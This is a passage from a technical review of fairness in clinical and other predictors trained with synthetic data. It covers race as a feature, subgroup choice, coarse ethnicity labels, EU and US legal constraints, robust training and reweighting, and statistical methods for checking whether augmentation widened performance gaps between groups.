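If the difference is real, leaving race out understates Group B's risk by five percentage points, and some people who need treatment may not get it. If doctors have missed half of Group B's cases, including race understates the group's risk by ten points, compared with five when race is left out. The lower estimate then becomes a reason to treat the group less, even though it results from past missed diagnoses.

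An ordinary test cannot distinguish the two situations. The test patients' outcomes come from the same records, so the predictor that uses race will look better calibrated in both. Researchers need evidence from outside the records, such as screening a random sample from each group.

A supporter of using race could reply that leaving it out does not correct for the missed diagnoses. Group B's predicted risk is still too low, and now Group A's is too low as well. If other features act as proxies for race, a predictor without race will still reproduce part of the error, as in the loan example. Correcting the recorded outcomes would be better.

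An opponent could answer that a developer can rarely correct outcomes that nobody recorded, and that race is at best a rough substitute for whatever causes the difference. On this view, the developer should measure the cause itself, such as smoking, income or access to a doctor. This is a good argument when such measurements exist. Otherwise, the developer has to decide which error is more likely and which would do more harm.

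In the Framingham data, a participant's race largely indicates which cohort they joined, and so when and how they entered the study, because the study added the Omni 1 cohort specifically to include minority residents. Some of the difference in CHD rates between Black and White participants may therefore be due to age or other differences between the cohorts. If the model's other features don't fully capture these differences, the model will attribute the rest to race, and a hospital using the predictor would apply that estimated effect of race to its own patients.

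Such an error in the indicator would hardly change the AUROC within a group, but it could determine how many of the group's members cross the threshold for treatment.

### Choosing the wrong groups

A developer who uses group labels still has to choose the groups, and usually picks the group for which the model performs badly. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, found that this choice can fail to help or even do harm. They name the survey by Mehrabi and colleagues, one of the two reviews behind Smolyak and colleagues' claim, as a source of the assumption their results contradict.

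They based the design of their experiments on a real case, in which a model for diagnosing chest X-rays worked better for one sex than for the other. Researchers tried balancing the training data by sex and altering the parts of the image that differ between men and women, but neither helped. The cause was that chest drains and ECG wires were visible in different proportions of men's and women's X-rays, and the model had learned to treat them as signs of disease. When researchers balanced the test images for this equipment, the performance gap between the sexes disappeared.

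Alloula and colleagues recreated this situation in four datasets. In the X-ray dataset, the model had to detect fluid around the lungs, and the misleading feature was a pacemaker. They selected training images so that relying on the pacemaker would give the right answer for 95% of one sex and 80% of the other. In the test images, the pacemaker did not help predict fluid. The other datasets contained handwritten digits, photographs of celebrities and online comments, each with its own misleading feature and pair of affected groups.

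They then applied four existing methods for reducing bias, varying only the groups they gave each method. The table shows results, averaged over the four datasets, for the two methods that change how much each record counts. Both measures compare the affected groups, such as men and women, whichever groups the method used.

| Groups given to the method | Accuracy for the worse-off group | Gap in accuracy |
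|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 0.705 | 0.064 |
| Affected groups | 0.694 | 0.072 |
| Random groups | 0.693 | 0.075 |
| Misleading feature combined with outcome | 0.779 | 0.032 |
| All three combined | 0.792 | 0.020 |

Dividing people into the affected groups, the obvious choice, worked no better than dividing them at random. Dividing them by misleading feature and outcome halved the average gap between the affected groups, even though the methods then had no information about who belonged to those groups.

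The evidence that good groups help is much stronger than the evidence that bad ones do harm. Results typically varied by 0.02 to 0.04 between repeated runs, so the drop from 0.705 to 0.694 could easily be chance, but the rise to 0.779 is too large to be. Across all the methods and datasets, Alloula and colleagues report that using the affected groups lowered overall performance in 10 of 16 experiments, by up to 0.14 in AUROC.

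They explain the results by how closely reweighting can match the training data to the test data. They measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Before reweighting, it was 0.527. Balancing by the affected group left it unchanged, balancing by misleading feature and outcome reduced it to 0.113, and balancing by all three reduced it to zero. The model performed better when the remaining mismatch was smaller, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.97.

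The calculation also shows that the experiment was limited, because the two affected groups were already equal in size in the training data and balancing them could not change anything. In Framingham, the minority groups are small and their risk factors may work differently. Alloula and colleagues acknowledge that they studied neither problem. Their results show that a performance gap between two groups is not enough evidence that group membership is the cause, but they leave open whether extra records from a small group would help.

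Some of their findings make the choice easier. Dividing useful groups more finely did not significantly change the results. The two reweighting methods also still beat ordinary training when some group labels were wrong, although performance began to fall once more than 10% of labels were wrong.

Finer groups may be necessary in medicine. Alloula and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Movva and colleagues, who found that performance often varies more within the four usual racial and ethnic categories than between them. A single score for Asian patients, for example, could hide good predictions for people of Chinese descent and poor ones for people of Indian descent. Smolyak and colleagues adapted their MIMIC-IV pipeline from the 2023 study but kept the four categories.

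Alloula and colleagues advise developers who don't know the cause of a gap to study the model's errors first, and say that applying no remedy may be better than guessing. But Bi and colleagues point out that searching for the responsible group is also risky, because small groups are hard to measure and easy to find by chance. If a developer checks 20 unrelated ways of dividing patients, none of which matters, and uses the conventional 5% threshold for significance, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to matter. Developers therefore need to confirm any group they find on patients whose records they didn't use in the search.

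## Generating data when group labels are missing or restricted

Most of the group-specific methods described so far need records labelled by group, both as examples for the model and to test its output. Many developers have no such labels, have only labels that are too broad, or aren't allowed to use the ones they have. They can still name a group in a prompt, because a request for "10 Black patients" discloses nothing about a real person. But they can't include examples from the group or check the output for stereotypes by comparing it with real members of the group. As a result, a group-unaware prompt is often their only option.

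### Missing and overly broad labels

Some organisations never collect group labels. US lenders, for instance, generally may not ask applicants about race except for mortgages and a few other purposes. More often, the labels are incomplete. In *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics*, a Scottish study, 11.5% of people had no recorded ethnicity, and they were generally older than the rest. Dropping them from the data would disproportionately remove older people.

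Broad labels can also hide performance gaps within a group. In *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) studied 418,000 emergency visits to the Boston hospital that supplied MIMIC-IV. Patients could describe themselves with a broad category, such as "Asian", or a finer one, such as "Asian - Chinese". This gave 26 finer groups within four broad ones.

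The researchers predicted hospital admission, critical outcomes (death in hospital or a rapid transfer to intensive care) and return visits within three days. They scored each predictor on AUROC, AUPRC, false positive rate and false negative rate. In 9 of the 12 combinations of outcome and metric, performance varied more among the finer groups within a broad category than among the four broad categories. This was still true when they shrank the broad groups to about the size of the finer ones, so small samples alone don't explain the variation.

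In all 12 combinations of category and outcome, at least one finer group's false positive rate differed significantly from that of its broad category. For AUROC, this was true in only 6. One reason is that outcomes were much more common in some finer groups than in others, and these differences in frequency were associated with differences in every measure except AUROC.

A group's size mostly did not predict how well the models worked for it. But in three of the four broad categories, the severity score that nurses assign on arrival was related to critical outcomes differently across the finer groups.

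A prompt for "Asian" patients would mix these patterns. Of the hospital's roughly 11,200 Asian patients, 36% identified as Chinese, 8% as Indian and 4% as Korean, while 45% gave no finer group. A prompt with twenty random examples would include about seven patients recorded as Chinese, and 40% of such prompts would include nobody recorded as Korean. Movva and colleagues cite earlier research showing that diabetes is nearly twice as common in Indian patients as in Chinese patients. Their own study covers only one hospital, where about 80% of patients gave no finer group, so the differences may not be the same elsewhere.

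### European rules on using group data

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits the use of "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories include racial or ethnic origin, religion, sexual orientation and health. They do not include age or sex, so developers face fewer obstacles to balancing a dataset by sex than by ethnicity.

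Explicit consent is one exception, but van Bekkum (2024) points out in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* that organisations often can't obtain valid consent. Another exception covers matters of substantial public interest, if an EU or national law provides for it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 was such a law. Its Article 10(5) let providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, process special categories of data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

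The exception applied only to high-risk systems, which left out many others. Van Bekkum gives the example of a Dutch dating app. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had found that the developer could and must adjust its algorithm to prevent discrimination. But dating apps are not high-risk under the Act, so the exception did not cover the sensitive data the developer needed.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a. The new article keeps the exception for providers of high-risk systems and extends it to organisations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. It does not require the newly covered organisations to look for bias. The Omnibus postponed many obligations for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update*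 (2026) explains, but developers don't have to wait until then to use the exception.

Article 4a sets six conditions. Under the first, developers may use the sensitive data only if they can't detect and correct the bias effectively with other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data". They must also record why other data would not be enough. The first condition is partly circular, because developers may need the exception to create the synthetic data that they would use instead of the sensitive data. Van Bekkum, writing about the same condition in the older article, notes that developers need a representative sample of real sensitive data to create representative synthetic data.

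Another condition bars developers from sending the data to other parties or giving them access to it. This seems to rule out putting real records labelled by ethnicity into a prompt for another company's language model, although it is unclear from the article whether a contractor counts as another party. Developers could avoid the question by running a model on their own computers. They must also delete the data once they have corrected the bias, or earlier if its retention period ends. Deleting the data makes it harder to repeat a test after switching to a new generator.

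### US rules on treatment and impact

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of race or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact means a neutral practice harms one group more than others without adequate justification, even if nobody intended it. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer whose diploma and test requirements excluded many more Black applicants than white applicants and had no proven connection to the job. Congress wrote the disparate impact standard into employment law in 1991.

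Trying to avoid disparate impact can expose an organisation to claims of disparate treatment. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because very few minority candidates would have been promoted. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. Adding synthetic records for one race is a less direct use of race than scoring people differently by race, but how courts would treat it is not settled.

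Federal policy turned against disparate impact claims in 2025. In April, President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to give them low priority, and in December the Justice Department removed disparate impact provisions from its rules for organisations it funds. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so workers can still sue over disparate impact under the 1991 employment provisions. The administration has continued to enforce the ban on disparate treatment, including against diversity programmes. In July 2025 guidance, the Justice Department also warned federally funded organisations against using neutral criteria as proxies for race. These changes lower developers' risk of federal action over unequal outcomes but raise it if they use race in a remedy.

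### Generating examples where a model fails

In *Targeted Data Generation*, He, Ribeiro and Khani (2023) look for clusters of mistakes rather than groups of people. They take texts that a trained text classifier has not seen and cluster them by the classifier's internal representation, so that texts it processes similarly end up together. They then select the clusters with the most errors.

They then estimate whether more data would help. They add half of a cluster's examples to the training data, retrain the classifier and calculate two changes:

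generalization = new accuracy on the rest of the cluster − old accuracy on it

interference = old accuracy on all validation data − new accuracy on it

Augmentation is promising if generalization is high and interference is close to zero. Interference was high on a dataset of duplicate questions, apparently because many labels were inconsistent. The researchers tried augmenting that dataset anyway in a pilot, but saw no tangible benefit and left it out of their results.

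For the other two datasets, GPT-3 generated new texts similar to those in each cluster. A person labelled them and kept those the classifier got wrong. To find useful texts faster, the researchers trained a small model on the cluster alone and prioritized texts on which it disagreed with the main classifier. Work on a cluster ended once the two models mostly agreed. Twelve people each worked on one cluster for up to about 90 minutes.

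The table shows percent accuracy on a sentiment task and an inference task, in which the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another.

| Test examples | Original model | Each cluster's own new data | All new data pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 2 worst clusters | 81.45 | 83.60 | 83.00 |
| Sentiment, all | 93.77 | – | 94.32 |
| Inference, 10 worst clusters | 60.57 | 65.03 | 64.85 |
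| Inference, all | 93.46 | – | 93.62 |

He and colleagues report gains of 2 to 13 percentage points within clusters, but this range leaves out clusters that did not improve. On the inference task, five of the ten clusters improved with their own new data, four stayed the same and one got worse. With pooled data, seven improved and three stayed the same.

The largest accuracy gain, from 54.84% to 67.74%, may reflect only four more correct answers. Every accuracy reported for that cluster is a multiple of 1/31, which suggests that it had 31 test examples and that correct answers rose from 17 to 21.

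Choosing where to add data seemed to matter. When the researchers used GPT-3 to augment randomly chosen sentiment examples instead, accuracy fell to 78.91% on the two worst clusters and to 93.17% overall. No independent test of the full method seems to have been published.

The clusters reflect patterns in language, such as pairs of sentences in which the classifier treats a suspicion as a fact. He and colleagues suggest that clusters may sometimes correspond to marginalised groups, but did not test this. Bi and colleagues point out that a clustering algorithm will divide even a homogeneous population into clusters, so finding a cluster does not show that a real group exists.

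The method would also be hard to use for patient records. A person can tell whether a film review is positive, but even a doctor can't say for certain whether an invented patient will develop heart disease within ten years.

### Training for the worst case

A developer can also train the predictor differently. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) uses distributionally robust training when group membership and even the number of groups are unknown.

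Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, a number that is higher when predictions are worse. Robust training instead minimizes the highest average loss that could result from reweighting the data within a set limit:

R(θ) = max E_Q[ℓ(θ; Z)], over all Q with D(Q‖P) ≤ r

Here θ stands for the model's weights, Z for a record and ℓ for the loss on that record. P is the original distribution of records, Q is a reweighted version of it, and E_Q is the average under Q. D is the chi-square divergence, which measures how far Q is from P, and r is the limit on that divergence.

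If the smallest group makes up a share α of the population, the researchers set

r = (1/α − 1)²

For a group that makes up 10% of the population, r is 81. Provably, no group of at least this size can then have an average loss above R(θ). Lowering R(θ) therefore lowers the upper bound on every such group's loss, even though the developer does not know who belongs to the group.

The training ignores records whose loss is below a threshold and, for the rest, squares the amount by which the loss exceeds it. The table shows the effect on four invented records, with a threshold of 0.5.

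| Loss | Share of ordinary total | Squared excess over 0.5 | Share of robust total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 19% | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1.0 | 31% | 0.25 | 23% |
| 1.4 | 44% | 0.81 | 76% |

The record with the worst prediction now accounts for three-quarters of the total. If a neglected group has many poorly predicted records, training will put more emphasis on fitting them.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested this on autocomplete systems trained on tweets in African American English and standard American English. Paid workers copied tweets using one of the systems, rated it from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used 1,000 responses to simulate how the number of users would change over time. With robust training, median satisfaction for the African American English tweets rose from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 70% to 85%, with a slight drop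 for the standard American English tweets. But the researchers assigned workers to a dialect, so the ratings don't necessarily come from people who speak it.

Robust training can't distinguish a neglected group from bad data, because both produce high losses. If a generator used for augmentation gives a healthy-looking patient the wrong diagnosis, robust training may give that record extra weight. Applying robust training only to real records would avoid this, but the synthetic records would keep their ordinary weight.

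Hashimoto and colleagues say their approach is unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans and admissions, partly because the people it prioritises may not belong to the demographic groups that have suffered discrimination.

He and colleagues later tested a related method, training their classifiers to minimize the loss in the worst of the clusters they had found. Average accuracy on those clusters fell from 60.57% to 58.57% on the inference task and from 81.45% to 80.37% on the sentiment task. This version used each example's cluster assignment, so it is not a direct test of the 2018 method. Some clusters were also small.

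### Reweighting with a representative sample

Choi, Grover and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*, use a small reference dataset that is representative of the population but has no group labels. They train a classifier to tell whether a record comes from the reference set or from the larger, biased one. Each record x in the biased set then gets the weight

w(x) = γ × c(x) / (1 − c(x))

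where c(x) is the classifier's probability that the record comes from the reference set, and γ is the size of the biased set divided by the size of the reference set. The generator learns from both datasets, with these weights on the biased one.

Suppose the biased set has 9,000 records, 10% of them from Group B, and the reference set has 1,000 records, half of them from Group B. If the features reveal the group and nothing else differs between the datasets, an ideal classifier would give these results.

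| | Reference records | Biased records | c(x) | Weight | Weighted biased records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 500 | 8,100 | 0.058 | 0.56 | 4,500 |
| Group B | 500 | 900 | 0.357 | 5.00 | 4,500 |

The weights balance the groups even though neither the classifier nor the developer has group labels. But the classifier responds to every difference between the datasets. If the reference set came from a hospital with different equipment, the weights would also favour records that resemble that equipment's output. The method also can't create records of people who are missing from both datasets.

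Choi and colleagues tested the method on CelebA, a celebrity photo dataset, using biased sets they had constructed. They measured bias as the difference in average predicted attributes, such as gender, between generated and reference images. Reweighting reduced this difference by 49.3% relative to the baselines at a bias setting of 0.9, and by 23.9% at 0.8. A simpler approach, giving the generator a label for each image's source dataset, did not work well, probably because the label carried too little information.

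Later research cast doubt on how accurately such experiments measure bias. Researchers usually use another classifier to decide, for example, whether a generated face is male or female. *Measuring Fairness in Generative Models (2021)* points out that even a perfectly fair generator may appear biased if this classifier makes mistakes. *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models (2023)* finds that the measurement error can be considerable even when the classifier is quite accurate overall, because the error depends on the classifier's accuracy for each class.

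Suppose a classifier is right for 95% of women and 85% of men. If half the generated faces are women, it will label 55% as women. If only 44% are women, it will label about 50% as women, and the generator will look balanced. Small differences between methods may be measurement error, although these findings don't show that reweighting failed.

A developer can't retrain a commercial language model this way, but could apply the same formula to the records it generates, treating those records as the biased set. That could correct the mix of patients. It would be less reliable for correcting how risk factors relate to disease within a small group, because a reference set of 1,000 people would include only 50 members of a group that makes up 5% of the population.

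### Why testing still needs labels

Without any group labels, nobody can confirm that one of these methods has closed a demographic gap. If a developer tests a predictor on 1,000 people, 100 of whom belong to Group B, and augmentation reduces mistakes from 100 to 90, the developer still can't tell whether the error rate for Group B fell.

| | Mistakes in Group A | Mistakes in Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
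| Before | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| After, if Group B gains | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| After, if Group B loses | 50 | 40 | 90 |

The developer sees only the last column, which is the same whether Group B's error rate has halved or doubled. Checking clusters of mistakes doesn't solve this, because Group B's members may be spread across many clusters. Guessing people's groups from their other features can also give misleading results, as in the earlier example of four types of applicant.

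The experiments on robust training and reweighting avoided this problem by using group information for evaluation. Hashimoto and colleagues used tweets already sorted by estimated dialect, and Choi and colleagues used attributes such as gender. A developer can do the same by training without labels and collecting them only for a test set. For example, the developer could ask patients to volunteer their group, though those who do may differ from those who decline.

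## How to measure whether synthetic data widened a gap

A developer can check whether augmentation widened a gap by training the same predictor with and without the synthetic records and scoring both versions on the same real people from each group. It is harder to tell a real change from chance and to work out what caused it. When a group has very few real patients, some researchers test on synthetic ones instead, but this works only if the generator represents the group accurately.

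### Comparing the changes in two groups

The developer first sets aside records of real people from every group and keeps them out of the training data and the prompts. *PaMIR* (2026), a benchmark of credit datasets, notes that researchers often measure the usefulness of synthetic data on records the generator has already seen.

The change for group k is

Δₖ = AUROCₖ(with synthetic records) − AUROCₖ(without them)

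This is the change that Andrey and colleagues define, with augmented data in place of purely synthetic data. If Group A scored higher to begin with, the gap between Groups A and B widens by

W = Δ_A − Δ_B

Statisticians call W a difference in differences. In the invented example below, one person in ten is sick in both groups.

| | Without synthetic records | With them | Change | 95% interval for the change |
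|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, 2,000 people tested | 0.780 | 0.800 | +0.020 | +0.008 to +0.032 |
| Group B, 300 people tested | 0.740 | 0.710 | −0.030 | −0.063 to +0.003 |
| Gap | 0.040 | 0.090 | +0.050 | +0.015 to +0.085 |

If 90% of the hospital's patients belong to Group A, the average change is a gain of 0.015, and a developer who looked only at the average would miss Group B's loss. The interval for the gap excludes zero, so the gap almost certainly widened. The interval for Group B just includes zero, so the gap may have widened only because Group A gained, with no loss for Group B. With 1,200 people from Group B, that group's interval would run from −0.047 to −0.013, and the loss would be clear.

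These intervals use Hanley and McNeil's formula and assume a correlation of 0.95 between the two versions' scores. The generic prompt's loss on CHD for Black participants was 0.016. Under the same assumptions, confirming a loss of that size would take about 1,500 people from the group, but at most 70 were available from Framingham.

### The paired bootstrap

With real data, the developer doesn't have to assume a correlation. A paired bootstrap estimates the interval directly:

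1. Draw people at random from each group's test set, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original.
2. Score both versions of the predictor on this sample, and calculate Δ_A, Δ_B and W.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times, and take the middle 95% of the values.

If some patients have several visits, the developer should draw patients rather than visits. When a group has few sick people, a sample may contain none, which leaves AUROC undefined. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for analysing performance by subgroup, avoids this by drawing sick and well people separately.

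The method is paired because both versions are tested on the same people in every sample. In the example above, treating the two versions' scores as independent would widen the interval for Group B to between −0.18 and +0.12.

*Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of early warning systems, gives a real example with only 42 people, whose gender was unknown. After recalibration, their false positive rate rose from 0.125 (interval 0 to 0.27) to 0.292 (interval 0.12 to 0.48). The overlap between these intervals doesn't settle whether the rate really changed. An interval for the change itself would be more informative.

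The bootstrap in that study kept each method's learned parameters fixed, so it measured only the uncertainty from the choice of test people. Synthetic data add another source of uncertainty, because a second request to the same language model returns different records. If Group B's change has a standard deviation of 0.02 between runs, the interval from a single run should be −0.081 to +0.021 instead of −0.063 to +0.003. Averaging over 20 runs, each with new prompt examples and new synthetic records, would narrow the interval almost to its original width.

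More resampling can't make up for a very small group. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) finds that bootstrap intervals for such groups can be off-centre and too narrow. Comparing many groups at once can also exaggerate the differences between them. If augmentation changed nothing in ten groups, and each measured change had a standard error of 0.05, the best and worst measured changes would still differ by about 0.15 on average. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) proposes a correction for this exaggeration and describes a real dataset in which apparently substantial disparities were no longer substantial after correction.

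### Controls for sample size, examples and wording

A clear loss for Group B shows that the synthetic records did harm but not why. The developer can separate the possible causes by adding the same number of records in several other ways. The table continues the invented example.

| Records added | Group B's AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.740 |
| Real records drawn again, from everyone | 0.740 |
| Real records drawn again, from Group B | 0.750 |
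| Generic prompt, examples from everyone | 0.710 |
| Generic prompt, examples from Group B | 0.745 |
| Prompt names Group B, examples from everyone | 0.715 |
| Prompt names Group B, examples from Group B | 0.755 |

Adding copies of real records to the training data tests the effect of sample size. The copies should include the same share of sick people as the synthetic records. For a logistic regression, copying every record the same number of times changes nothing unless the developer also penalizes large weights. Copying only Group B's records gives that group more influence, as upweighting does. Here, the group-specific prompt improves on no augmentation by 0.015 but on copies of Group B's records by only 0.005, so most of its apparent benefit didn't require a language model.

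The last four rows show the effect of the examples separately from the effect of the prompt's wording. Taking the examples from Group B adds 0.035 with the generic prompt and 0.040 with the prompt that names the group. Naming the group adds only 0.005 or 0.010, depending on the examples. Smolyak and colleagues ran only the equivalents of the fourth and last rows, which differ by 0.045 in this example. A developer who saw only those two rows might attribute the improvement to naming the group, when it came mostly from the examples.

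Under the earlier assumptions, distinguishing a difference of 0.005 from zero would take about 13,000 test people from Group B. A developer with a few hundred can detect only large effects. For that developer, the controls are mainly useful for finding out whether a large effect has a simple explanation.

Some researchers already use copies as a baseline, as in *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?* (2025), which compares ways to augment text. An older method such as SMOTE is also worth including. *Below what training size do deep tabular generators stop beating trivial baselines?* (2026) reports a test with 200 records from Adult, a census dataset. Predictors trained on the real records averaged an AUROC of 0.855. Those trained on SMOTE's output averaged 0.822, and those trained on records from CTGAN, a neural generator, averaged 0.536, barely better than guessing.

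### Resampling in 13 health datasets

Huet-Dastarac, Dankar and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Pretrained Generative Models for Augmenting Small Health Data*, ran the sample-size control on a larger scale. They drew 50 or 350 records from each of 13 health datasets and added between 5 and 10,000 synthetic records, which came from four generators trained only on the small sample and three language models fine-tuned on it. They then tested the predictors on 10,000 real records per dataset.

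They used two types of predictor, LGBM and TabPFN. LGBM is a widely used method based on decision trees. TabPFN, which performed best overall, is a neural network pretrained on many artificial prediction tasks.

| Comparison | 50 real records | 350 real records |
|---|---|---|
| LGBM, gain in AUROC from language-model records | 0.076 | 0.008 |
| TabPFN, gain in AUROC from augmentation | 0.009 | 0.001 |
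| TabPFN, difference between resampled real records and the best synthetic ones | 0.006 | 0.001 |

For TabPFN, resampling real records did about as well as the best synthetic data. Neither difference in the last row was statistically significant. Huet-Dastarac and colleagues conclude that the gains came mainly from the larger sample, and they recommend resampling because it is fast and transparent.

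That conclusion goes further than the control supports. TabPFN gained so little from augmentation that there was almost no improvement to explain, and its AUROC gains were not statistically significant. LGBM gained substantially with 50 records, but the researchers did not report a resampling control for it. The language models may therefore have given LGBM information that copies could not.

The study also gives little evidence about prompting a model like GPT-4 Turbo. Its largest language model had 8 billion parameters, and the researchers fine-tuned it on a few hundred records at most instead of asking it to use its medical knowledge. They reported no results by demographic group, so resampling could match synthetic data on average but do better for one group and worse for another.

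### Testing on synthetic people

When a group has only a few dozen real test patients, a developer could generate thousands of synthetic ones and score the predictor on those. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023), van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues trained CTGAN on the real test set and used it to generate equal numbers of test records for each group. They compared the resulting accuracy estimates with estimates from a much larger set of real people.

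All the information in the synthetic records comes from the real test set, but the generator can learn patterns from everyone and apply them to the small group. For combinations of two attributes, such as young women, accuracy estimates were off by an average of 11.9 percentage points with synthetic records and 20.3 with the small real test set.

Applying other groups' patterns can also produce large errors. The next table shows the errors of the synthetic estimates for five racial groups, from an experiment comparing three generators, of which CTGAN performed best.

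| Group's share of the data | Error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 86% | 0.3 |
| 9% | 17.6 |
| 3% | 3.0 |
| 1% | 1.1 |
| 1% | 1.0 |

The data appear to be from the Adult dataset, in which Black people make up about 9%. The error for that group varied by only about 0.3 points between repeats, so the estimate was wrong by about the same amount each time. The researchers also suggest training several generators and using the spread of their estimates as a measure of uncertainty, although this can't reveal an error that all the generators share. With fewer than ten real people in a group, the intervals were 0.1 to 0.2 wide, and the researchers advise collecting more data.

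Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to intensive care in *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series*. They divided patients into 32 groups by age, sex and ethnicity, then used 80% of each group as the reference and the other 20% as a small real test set. The table shows the average error in AUROC, measured against the reference.

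| Dataset and outcome | Small real test | Synthetic patients | Groups in which synthetic patients did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, death | 0.075 | 0.050 | 76% |
| eICU, long stay | 0.044 | 0.028 | 72% |
| MIMIC-III, death | 0.142 | 0.081 | 84% |
| MIMIC-III, long stay | 0.067 | 0.042 | 76% |

The comparison favours the synthetic patients, because the generator learned from all of a group's patients, including the 80% in the reference. A generator that simply memorised its training data would have done very well on this test. A developer who needs synthetic test patients has only the small sample.

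### Chest CT images by age and sex

In a July 2026 study of chest CT images, *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, the same team (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026) tried synthetic data for both training and testing. They fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 with prompts that gave a patient's age, sex and COVID-19 status. They generated 40,000 images, with equal numbers for each combination, and trained classifiers to detect COVID-19.

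The table shows the Matthews correlation coefficient for ten groups defined by age and sex. The coefficient is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than chance.

| Training data | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 58,499 real images | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| 58,499 real and 40,000 synthetic images, mixed | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 500 real and 40,000 synthetic images, mixed | 0.70 | 0.16 |
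| 40,000 synthetic images, then 585 real ones | 0.81 | 0.52 |

When there were few real images, training on the synthetic images first and the real ones afterwards more than tripled the worst group's score compared with mixing them. This agrees with Li and Zou's proof that later training on real records can correct errors learned from synthetic ones. A developer who finds that augmentation hurt a group could therefore try changing the training order before discarding the synthetic data.

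The comparison with 58,499 real images is less convincing. The generator had learned from 62,829 other real images, so the method needed far more than 585 real images. The researchers also appear to have tested the classifiers on those same 62,829 images, judging from the study's description of its data. If so, the synthetic images could have passed on information about the test. Such a leak is less likely to explain the effect of training order, because both methods used the same synthetic images.

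For the testing experiment, the researchers compared a small real test set and a synthetic one with a reference set of 71,037 real images. Scores on the synthetic set put the groups in the same order as the reference (rank correlation 1.00), while the small real set had a rank correlation of 0.61. Both correlations are based on only seven groups. The average error in a group's score depended on how many real images the small set contained.

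| Real test images in the group | Error with small real test | Error with synthetic test |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,500 | 0.183 | 0.081 |
| 1,500 or more | 0.070 | 0.178 |

The images are slices of scans, and the small real set averaged about 90 slices per patient. A group with 1,500 images may therefore represent only about 17 people, which helps explain why the estimates from real data were so poor below 1,500 images. The researchers drew the reference from a pool of images, about 70% of which came from the generator's training data, so the two again overlapped.

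A study of chest X-rays, *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026), avoids this overlap by keeping the reference images out of the generator's training. In the nine rarest combinations of age, sex and race, the average error in AUROC was 0.023 with synthetic images and 0.074 with 6 to 47 real ones. Real images did better in the nine most common combinations, with an error of 0.010 compared with 0.038 for synthetic ones. The experiment tested only one classifier, but it is the best evidence of the three that synthetic patients can help measure performance in a rare group.

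### When the generator misrepresents the group

A test on synthetic data measures how well a predictor works on the generator's version of a group. Suppose a symptom occurs in 40% of sick people and 20% of well people in Group B, and a predictor uses only this symptom. The predictor's true AUROC in Group B is 0.60.

| Test set | Expected AUROC | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 real people, 10 of them sick | 0.60 | 0.08 |
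| Synthetic, symptom in 44% of sick people | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| Synthetic, symptom in 80% of sick people | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The errors for the synthetic tests assume a very large number of synthetic people. A slightly inaccurate generator is more useful here than 100 real people, but a very inaccurate one is much worse, and generating more people only narrows the confidence interval around a wrong estimate. Bi and colleagues cite research that found severely miscalibrated confidence intervals when analysts treated synthetic data as real. The developer would need data from more real members of Group B to know which row applies, a circular dependency that Kulynych and colleagues describe.

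The problem is worse when the same generator supplies both the training and the test records. Suppose the original predictor relied on a blood test and had an AUROC of 0.70 on both real and synthetic members of Group B. Retraining with added synthetic records that exaggerate the symptom makes the predictor rely on the symptom instead. Its AUROC falls to 0.60 on real members of Group B but rises to 0.80 on synthetic ones, so a test on synthetic records would show an improvement even though performance on real people had worsened.

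Using a different generator for the test data helps only if it doesn't share the first one's errors, and language models often share errors. The studies above also used generators trained on real data from the population in question, so their results may not carry over to a language model given 20 examples in a prompt. The labels on a language model's test data also need checking. In *Large language models to identify social determinants of health* (2024), researchers asked ChatGPT to write sentences about matters such as patients' housing or employment, for use as a test set. Human reviewers found that only 480 of the 538 sentences mentioned any of these matters.

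Reviewers can catch mistakes of that kind by reading, but they cannot catch a wrong link between risk factors and disease that way. A synthetic test is therefore better for deciding which groups need more real participants than for deciding whether augmentation harmed those groups.
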